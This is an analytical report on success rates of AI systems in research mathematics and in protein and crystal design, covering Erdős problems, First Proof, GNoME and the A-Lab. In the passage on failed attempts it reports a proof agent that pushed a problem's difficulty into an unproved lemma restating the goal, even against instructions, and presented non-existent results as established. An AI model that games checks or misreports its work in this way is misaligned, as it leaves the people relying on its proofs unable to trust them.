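*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. In at least 83% of these cases, the original wording was clear and the translation into Lean was wrong. AI provers help find such errors. When one proves or disproves an open conjecture in the collection, it usually succeeds because the statement contains a mistake.

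Sometimes the original wording of a problem is ambiguous. Take the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a given set. If that share approaches a single value as N grows, that value is the set's density. For some sets it never does, and mathematicians then distinguish an upper density from a lower one. Two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mentioned only "density". Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that their agent found proofs for the reading in which the share must approach a single value. After people changed the statements to lower density in the first problem and upper density in the second, the agent resolved those too. The lower-density version of the second problem remains open.

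A formal proof is easier to trust if someone else wrote the formal statement in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can produce infinite speeds in finite time. Its Lean version used a statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection, almost unchanged. Even so, Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that there is a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

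Lean also can't show whether a theorem matters. It would accept a proof of the sum of two random ten-digit numbers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues more than 1,200 Erdős problems, thinks many of the ones AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

### What the attempts have yielded

Bloom's website has been the most popular source of test problems. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 problems that the site listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts assessed the candidate solutions and counted 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and the other eight problems already had published solutions. Liu counts four new solutions.

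Tsoukalas and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used an agent that must produce a Lean proof. It resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the 9 statements come from seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. Two of the others remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

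The First Proof project uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026, *First Proof*) released ten of these in February for people to attempt as they liked. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit, and about 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A third batch followed in October with five systems.

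Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom chose 68 open conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. They gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, Adamczewski and Bloom accidentally allowed it nearly twice the intended budget, and they corrected for this by leaving out a disproof that had cost $405. Epoch AI plans to test new models as they appear, but published solutions will eventually reach the models' training data.

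The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems.

| Attempt | Passed | Out of | Budget | Human help | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 5 new solutions, 8 found in print | 700 | — | Experts assessed candidates | Experts read the proofs |
| Formal search, Erdős statements | 9 | 353 | A few hundred dollars per problem | None during search | Lean; experts checked the statements |
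| Formal search, number sequences | 44 | 492 | — | None during search | Lean; people checked statements and novelty |
| First Proof 1, OpenAI model | About 5 | 10 | — | People chose among some attempts | Expert review |
| First Proof 1, Aletheia | 6 | 10 | — | — | Majority of assessors |
| First Proof 2, ProofCouncil | 6 | 10 | About $350 per problem | None | Two or three referees each |
| First Proof 2, GPT-5.5 Pro | 4 | 9 | About $12 per problem | None | Two or three referees each |
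| First Proof 3, ProofCouncil | 9 | 10 | About $190 per problem | None | Two or three referees each |
| First Proof 3, GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 10 | About $4 per problem | None | Two or three referees each |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 68 | $300 per problem | None | Lean |
| The same, with extra attempts | 5 | 68 | Over $220,000 in all | None | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release | 372 families of results | About 4,000 problems | About 3 hours of computing per result | OpenAI selected and grouped outputs | Lean for some; about half not fully verified at release |

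ProofCouncil is an academic team's program that calls commercial models many times. The GPT-5.5 Pro figure comes from *ProofCouncil* (2026) and excludes the one problem on which a technical fault stopped the team's system. Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems in the second batch, but no single system solved more than six.

Astra passed 70% of the First Proof problems and 3% of the Erdős conjectures, although its budget per conjecture was about 80 times its budget per First Proof problem. The First Proof problems had human proofs of at most twelve pages, while mathematicians had studied most of the Erdős conjectures intensively for decades. The Erdős test also required proofs written in Lean, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to turn it into code, especially if Lean's library lacks results the argument needs. So these percentages depend at least as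 much on the choice of problems as on the model.

The way problems are chosen can also lower a score. Before the second batch of First Proof, the contributors tried candidate questions on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each. None of those models solved any of the ten questions that the organisers kept.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, he identified four weaknesses in this evidence: developers announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose their costs, don't make clear how much people helped, and may not know how much of a solution was already published. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems.

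Selective reporting distorts a success rate more than anything else. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten research problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. The result would be astonishing if there were ten such problems and still impressive if there were a thousand, but a thousand would mean a much lower success rate for anyone planning to use the model.

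The same problem affects surveys of published work. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. The papers that disclosed a substantial mathematical contribution from AI contained 717 mentions of named open problems, and described 71% of these as fully resolved. But mathematicians seldom post papers about failed attempts to solve a problem with a model. The figure also relies on the papers' own descriptions, which Jin and colleagues used another model to classify.

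More attempts find more solutions, so the results depend on how much is spent. Adamczewski and Bloom spent about $20,000 on their main test, where two conjectures were solved, and more than $220,000 in total to bring the number to five. Astra solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved one of the three later ones in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. Counting only the best result for each conjecture would hide the difference between those Astra solves reliably and those it solves occasionally.

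It can be hard for outsiders to tell how much people helped with an AI's proof. For some problems in the first round of First Proof, people at OpenAI picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI also passed material back and forth between its research model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs, and said the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. A public register of AI work on Erdős problems, which stopped updating at the end of June 2026, listed 57 problems under standalone AI work and 116 under significant collaboration with people. It included partial and incorrect results and gave no total for attempts, so these counts don't give a success rate.

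Aletheia's success rate on 700 problems was 1.9% (13 problems) if solutions found in print are counted, and 0.7% if they are not. Some of the other 687 problems may also have forgotten solutions, which would further reduce the number that were truly open.

A family in OpenAI's count can contain a main theorem, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so it is not equivalent to a solved problem. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems therefore does not give a success rate of 9%. One family shows that certain functions, including the one in the Riemann hypothesis, have no zeros in a region where the real part exceeds 7/8. The full hypothesis requires the same down to 1/2. If the problem posed was the full hypothesis, the model failed to solve it but still proved something important.

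OpenAI also selected which outputs to publish, and about half had not been fully verified. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because they shared a sign error, and within days it had revised fourteen others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because readers had only just begun checking them. Liu reports that a checking program he helped develop found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Mistakes can range from a slip in a formula to a gap that invalidates the proof, so this doesn't show how many of the theorems are false.

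### What kind of novelty the successes show

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post. The label "open" on Bloom's site was easy to misread. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Finding a forgotten paper saves a mathematician from repeating the work, but it adds no new mathematics.

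Three months later, a system that combined GPT-5.2 Pro with a Lean prover named Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728, about when some products of factorials divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. The proof counts the carries that occur when a number is doubled and shows that some numbers produce enough carries for every relevant prime. The theorem was new, but Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar methods on related questions. Small changes to the argument then solved two more problems on the list.

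In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and suitably scaled grids give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, meaning more slowly than n^(1+c) for any fixed c above zero. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows by using number fields, which are systems of numbers from algebraic number theory that extend the ordinary fractions. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a top journal.

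eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI said it had tried a general-purpose model, rather than one built for the task, on "a collection of Erdős problems". Without the size of the collection, nobody can calculate how often the model produces ideas this good. Days later, Anthropic reported that its own model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which suggests that the result was not a fluke of one model.

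One of OpenAI's ten results from August was a proof that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shufflings of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Nobody had known whether every group is sofic, but the proof built on papers from 2016 and 2019. Bloom rated the August results above the unit distance disproof, so one theorem can be more important than another even if more of its ingredients were already available.

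After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but it later changed that wording. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused the company of effectively plagiarising his research on packing balls in spaces of very high dimension. Liu adds that researchers said key ideas in the release may have come from their unpublished work. A missing citation makes a model's contribution look larger than it was, even if the theorem is new and correct.

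On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the result is evidence about what a mathematician and a model can do together. It is harder to establish how much of the argument is new, because people have to understand a proof before they can compare its ideas with earlier ones.

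These cases differ in how much was available beforehand. The answers found in October 2025 had already been published. Later results could build on a closely related method for problem 728, recent results for the non-sofic group, and tools from a distant field for unit distances. In March 2026, Jeremy Howard described AI's mathematical results as combinations of closely related human work. That description fits problem 728 well but fits the unit distance disproof poorly, because the disproof connected two fields that specialists in the problem had not connected in this way.

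First Proof provides more controlled evidence of the same range. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had published for a similar problem, and some copied his terms and labels without citing him. On a problem about random processes, however, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

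Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a hard problem may not require a new idea. People also solve open problems by combining known techniques, and a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to tell such a change from a real innovation. Bloom still considers the solutions to three well-studied Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, a watershed for AI in mathematics.

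One of Astra's extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two form such a set, which for n = 4 is {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The powers of two give 0.5 × 2^n, and the best known sets had reached about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes, provided n is large enough.

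### Correct proofs that experts struggle to read

While trying to understand that disproof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly understood any of Astra's five solutions. The proofs establish that the results are true, but other people need to know which step is the key one before they can use it elsewhere.

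Referees for First Proof found that AI solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. One correct solution was so pedantic that the referees lost track of the argument. The solutions to the geometry problem had no diagrams, which mathematicians in that field need in order to follow a construction. But the quality of the writing varied, and the referees thought one solution by GPT-5.5 Pro was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human proof.

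For the third batch, the organisers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil passed on correctness for nine problems but received full marks for exposition on only four. A blank answer scored zero, but a wrong proof could receive a negative score because it wastes readers' time.

Proofs written only in Lean are even harder for people to understand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second would take a person more than six months without sleep. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, so much of the original length was unnecessary. Even the shorter version is far longer than most mathematical papers, and Lean code seldom includes an explanation of why anyone would try a particular step.

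None of the yields in the table measures the ability to ask a good question or invent a useful definition. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this ability at least as important as proving results, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) than to prove them.

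### What the model contributes and what checking adds

Most of these systems carry out all three of Sutton's steps, since they try varied arguments, evaluate them and keep the ones that work. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested how complex such a system needs to be. Their full agent kept a population of partial proofs, had other models rank them, and could call a separate prover for small goals. In their basic agent, a language model only wrote proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages. The basic agent also solved all nine Erdős statements, but it cost more on the hardest ones. The comparison covered only statements that the full agent had already solved, so it could not show whether either agent would solve problems that the other missed.

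The failed attempts show why the checker was necessary. The agent often moved a problem's whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words. It did this even when instructed not to. In several cases it left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result, but the researchers found that the result did not exist. A reader might have accepted either kind of lemma in a proof written in ordinary prose.

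A model can still solve many problems without a proof checker. In the third batch of First Proof, Astra solved seven of ten problems with one call per problem, for $36 in total, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. Among the nine second-batch problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil also solved two more than GPT-5.5 Pro did with a single call. These differences are too small to measure the benefit of repeated calls precisely. Jiang and colleagues caution that the third-batch systems used different models and tools, so the gap in that batch doesn't isolate the effect of the program built around the model.

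Liu lists several problems that a model failed to solve alone but solved inside a program that generates and checks arguments. In one, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a wrong proof, while a system using GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. In another test, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without noticing an error that a dedicated checking program then found. Liu helped build these programs and selected the examples, so the examples show that checking can help but not how often it does.

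There is less evidence about whether a model can identify which of its proofs are right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems in the third batch, which avoided the risk of negative scores on them. It passed three of the five it answered.

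Even a single call tests more than imitation, because Astra had web search in the third batch and commercial reasoning models have usually had reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased models behind the unit distance disproof and the October release. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers would need to give its base version, its trained version and the complete system the same unpublished problems with the same budget, and count the wrong proofs that each presents as finished.

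## How often new outputs work in biology and materials science, where only experiments can tell

A new protein or crystal has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to make it and measure what it does. These fields still suit the study of extrapolation well, because researchers can measure how far a design lies from known examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters that stand for the 20 standard kinds. If a design of 200 letters matches its closest known relative at 140 positions, the two have a sequence identity of 70%. The laboratory result also doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For example, a test can show whether a new enzyme, a protein meant to speed up a chemical reaction, does so.

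### Why the yield depends on the filter

A model can write a protein sequence in milliseconds, but making and testing the protein is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore generate many sequences, score them by computer, then make and test a few of the top scorers. The success rate they report is the share of tested proteins that work, so it depends on the scoring as well as the model.

Suppose a model generates a million designs, 1% of which would work. A filter that keeps half of the working designs and 0.5% of the others leaves 5,000 that work and 4,950 that don't, so about half of the designs tested in the laboratory would work. A second model whose designs work 10% of the time would look much worse if its developers tested a random sample.

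Johnson, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Computational scoring and experimental evaluation of enzymes generated by neural networks*, tested how well filtering picks out working designs in two families of common enzymes. They made 72 designs that passed their filter and 72 that failed it, matched for sequence identity. Of the designs that passed, 74% were active, compared with 42% of those that failed. The filter combined simple checks with scores from two other networks, one for the sequence and one for how well the sequence suited its predicted structure. A structure-prediction program's confidence scores were a poor guide by themselves, since they were often high for inactive designs too.

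An earlier round of the same study shows how much sequence preparation matters. Only 2 of 72 designs from two neural networks worked, but none of the 18 natural enzymes from one of the families worked either. The researchers had trimmed the sequences too far, often removing the part where two copies of the protein join. After they corrected the training data, at least half the designs were active for three of the four combinations of network and enzyme family.

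### ProGen's lysozymes

In *Large language models generate functional protein sequences across diverse families*, Madani, Krause and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, ProGen, to predict the next amino acid in 280 million protein sequences. They trained it further on 55,948 lysozymes, enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls, and used it to generate a million new lysozyme sequences. They then trained another network to distinguish natural lysozymes from ProGen's and ranked the designs by its scores. They ranked each band of sequence identity separately, so the designs least similar to known proteins were compared only with one another. They synthesized 100 designs, choosing 90 from this ranking and 10 by ProGen's own probabilities. The designs were 40% to 90% identical in sequence to the closest known protein.

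Of 90 ProGen designs tested for activity, 66 (73%) worked, compared with 53 of 90 natural lysozymes (59%). The natural lysozymes had not gone through the same ranking as the designs, so the difference doesn't show that ProGen's lysozymes are better than natural ones. Some of the enzymes that failed in the test tube, whether natural or designed, might still work in a living organism.

A design counted as working if its signal was clearly above that of proteins with no lysozyme activity, which is a low bar. Few proteins in either group came within a factor of ten of the lysozyme from hen's eggs. But the two designs that Madani and colleagues studied more closely were about as efficient as the egg enzyme. One differed from its nearest natural relative by 18 amino acids and the other by 53.

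The researchers also tested ProGen designs with less than 40% identity to any known protein. Of 89 such designs, 78 were produced in good quantity, and 24 of those dissolved properly. They purified six, and all six were active but much weaker than the egg enzyme. The most distant, at 31.4% identity, was about 200 times less efficient.

Johnson and colleagues later tested 84 lysozymes, most of them new ProGen designs, and could purify only 14. Only two were active, the same two that had matched the egg enzyme in the original study. They suggest that ProGen and its filter both need further training on each enzyme family. The production method probably explains part of the failure, since they grew their proteins in living bacteria, while most of the original tests used a cell extract. The 84 included 12 lysozymes already reported as active, four of them natural, and ten of those 12 failed.

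### A distant fluorescent protein from ESM3

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3, a larger protein model that learns to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, structure and described function. The group used it to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow and that biologists use as a label. A few random changes usually stop such a protein from glowing.

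The prompt given to ESM3 specified six key amino acids and the structure of a short stretch near the part that emits light. ESM3 filled in the rest, software ranked tens of thousands of candidates, and researchers made 88. According to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*, about 17 (19%) glowed measurably. The designs that glowed as brightly as natural proteins were closer to known sequences. A more distant one, with 57% identity to its nearest known relative, was about 50 times dimmer and took a week to develop its glow.

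The group then started a second set of designs from the dim protein. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's paper on its own model, reports that several of these were about as bright as natural proteins. The best, called esmGFP, differs from its nearest known relative at 96 of 229 positions (58% identity). That relative is itself an engineered protein, and the closest natural one differs from esmGFP at 107 positions.

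The 500 million years in the paper's title is an estimate of how long natural fluorescent proteins take to drift this far apart. It measures only distance, and esmGFP is no better than natural proteins. The success also depended on an experiment halfway through that identified the distant design worth developing. The 19% yield covers both near and distant designs, so it is not the chance that a design as distant as esmGFP will work.

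### Yield against distance

The best direct evidence on distance from the training data comes from Netti, Hinds and colleagues' *Expanding functional protein sequence space using high entropy generative models* (2026). They designed versions of chorismate mutase, an enzyme that bacteria and plants need to make some amino acids, and put each design into bacteria to test whether it could do the natural enzyme's job. Their four models are simpler than language models. Each is fitted to 1,259 natural sequences to capture how often each amino acid occurs at each position and how often pairs of amino acids occur together at two positions. The models differ in how many pairwise terms they keep.

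For each model, the researchers randomly chose 250 designs from each of three distance bands, picking only from the 10% in that band that the model scored highest. The table gives the share that worked.

| Pairwise terms kept | 20–25% different from nearest natural sequence | 40–45% different | 60–65% different |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.6% | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| About 3%, added one at a time | 31.8% | 12.6% | 2.0% |
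| About 3%, left after pruning | 23.9% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| About 12%, left after pruning | 30.9% | 5.2% | 0.4% |

Yield fell with distance for every model, and it fell faster farther out. It dropped by a factor of 2 to 6 from the first band to the second, and by a factor of at least 6 from the second to the third. The figures for the third model are less reliable, because only 84 of its 250 most distant designs could be tested.

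Even these low yields are far better than chance. *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (2026) describes a test on a catalytic RNA molecule 197 letters long. Random changes destroyed its activity after about 10 to 15 substitutions, but some designs from a model of the same type still worked with about 60. The model had learned which changes can go together.

The total number of working proteins can rise with distance even as the yield falls, because the number of possible sequences grows enormously. Netti and colleagues estimate that the last model in the table can reach far more working enzymes than the second, despite its lower yield at a distance, because it draws on a range of sequences about 10^16 times larger. Their estimate is probably too high, since it applies a success rate from the highest-scoring tenth of designs to everything the model can produce. For a laboratory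 that can run only 250 tests, the yield matters more than the total number of working enzymes.

The other protein studies seem to disagree with this one, but they may have missed a gradual decline. Johnson and colleagues found that identity did not predict activity between 70% and 90%, but a decline could be hard to see over so narrow a range. ProGen's designs were produced equally well from 40% to 90% identity, and many of the distant ones were active, but its 100 designs came to only about 20 per identity band. If 14 of 20 designs work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

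ProGen's filter was also much stricter. Madani and colleagues made only one in every 10,000 designs, while Netti and colleagues sampled from the top tenth of each band. ProGen was trained on far more sequences, and its designs needed only a detectable signal to pass the test. Any of these differences could have kept its yield up, and no experiment has separated their effects. Netti and colleagues trained some small transformers on the same enzyme family but did not make any of the transformers' designs.

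On balance, the share of designs that work falls beyond some distance from natural sequences, and that distance depends on the protein, the model and the filter. All these designs also do jobs that natural proteins already do. Madani and colleagues say they don't expect ProGen to produce a new fold that catalyses an unnatural reaction, so the results show extrapolation in sequence much more than in function.

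### What GNoME meant by stable

Researchers often disagree about whether a predicted crystal is new, a problem that barely arises with lysozymes. The largest set of predictions comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). Other software produced more than a billion candidates, mainly by swapping elements in known crystals, and GNoME's networks, which are not language models, predicted their energies. The researchers then checked the promising ones with density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating a material's energy, and retrained the networks on the results.

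"Stable" here means that a crystal has less energy than any mixture of other known materials with the same overall composition. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0 and the compound AB has an energy of −1 per atom. A mixture with half its atoms in pure A and half in AB has the same composition as A₃B and an energy of −0.5, so A₃B is stable if its energy is lower, say −0.6. If someone then finds A₂B with an energy of −0.9, a mixture of A and A₂B with the same composition as A₃B has an energy of −0.675. This is lower than −0.6, so A₃B no longer counts as stable.

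Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another. Energy calculations confirmed under 6% of predictions in the first round and over 80% in the last. The networks also predicted well for crystals of five or more elements, although the training data included crystals of no more than four. When the researchers repeated some calculations with a more accurate method, about 85% of the crystals were still stable.

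All of this concerns calculated energies. A crystal calculated to be stable can still be impossible to make by any known method, or useless once made. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, so at least some of GNoME's predictions were right. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so dividing 736 by the 381,000 predictions doesn't give a success rate.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri objected in 2024 that many of the entries were neither new nor useful. They questioned whether low-energy structures should be called discoveries on that basis alone, but didn't dispute that the energies are low. Apart from the 736 matches and some computer screening for uses such as batteries, Merchant and colleagues had little evidence that the structures were discoveries.

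### The A-Lab and its correction

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was an attempt to test such predictions quickly. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Language models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots carried out the recipes, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which form when crystals scatter X-rays. If a recipe failed, another program proposed a new one. The paper originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

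In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the A-Lab as their main example of what can go wrong. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they questioned whether the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was reliable and pointed out that the analysis neglected disorder. In many crystals, two kinds of atom share the same sites at random. A database of calculated structures lists only versions in which each kind has its own fixed sites, so a crystal that chemists already know in disordered form can appear there as a new compound.

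In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in *Author Correction*. They removed one target because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. They also said "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

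The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can make many of the compounds it attempts, but does not establish how many were new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* checks this by measuring the geometric distance between a crystal and its closest match in a large catalogue of experimental structures. Two of the A-Lab's products were already in the catalogue with the same composition. The target that the correction removed was very close to a known oxide of zinc and chromium, but had iron in place of some of the chromium.

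The A-Lab's corrected success rate is 63% of targets, but only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. Many of the samples counted as successes also contained large amounts of other compounds. Recipes based on published work succeeded more often when the target closely resembled known materials, the closest parallel here to the protein results on distance. A target's calculated stability did not clearly predict whether the A-Lab could make it. But nearly all the targets had passed a stability filter, so the test provides little evidence about less stable ones.

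### MatterGen and a laboratory run by language models

Microsoft's MatterGen is closer to a language model in that it generates crystals itself. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes it as a diffusion model that people can train further to produce materials with particular properties. As a demonstration, its developers had one predicted compound made, TaCr₂O₆, though a single compound can't show how often the model's outputs work. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, reports that the product had the predicted proportions of each element but was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same sites, whereas MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal. Juelsholt considers this a general weakness of such tools, which often classify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

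*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) tested whether new materials were useful as well as whether they could be made. Language-model agents proposed samples of lithium compounds that might conduct ions well enough for use in batteries. A sample succeeded if it was both fairly pure and conductive. Successes rose from one in the first 75 samples (1.33%) to four in the last 75 (5.33%). Even if the agents had learned nothing, chance alone would put at least four of those five successes in the last 75 samples nearly one time in five.

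### From 10,000 candidates to a useful material

The calculation below uses these rates to estimate how quickly a list of predicted crystals shrinks. It starts with 10,000 candidates that a network as good as GNoME's final version has already selected. Three of the rates are assumptions. The 5% for usefulness is close to the best rate in the battery experiment, but that experiment counted samples from one family of compounds, and the rate for new crystals in general could be far lower.

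| Step | Rate | Basis | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically sensible structure | 90% | Assumed | 9,000 |
| Not already known, even in disordered form | 50% | Assumed | 4,500 |
| Stable compared with earlier databases | 80% | GNoME, last round | 3,600 |
| Still stable compared with the other new crystals | 17% | GNoME, 381,000 of 2.2 million | 612 |
| Stable by a more accurate calculation | 85% | GNoME, repeated calculations | 520 |
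| Made in a laboratory | 63% | A-Lab, corrected | 328 |
| Useful for some purpose | 5% | Assumed | 16 |

About 16 of the 10,000 candidates, or 0.16%, would be new and useful materials. If only 10% of the candidates were new, the number would fall to about 3. The network's selection matters even more. With the 6% rate from GNoME's first round instead of 80%, the same software would propose the candidates, but only about one would be a new and useful material.

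Multiplying the rates also assumes that passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next, which is doubtful. For example, the A-Lab tried to make only compounds that should survive in air, and many of GNoME's would not. Crystals that closely resemble known ones are probably easier to make but less likely to be new, so a filter that raises the success rate at one step can lower it at another.
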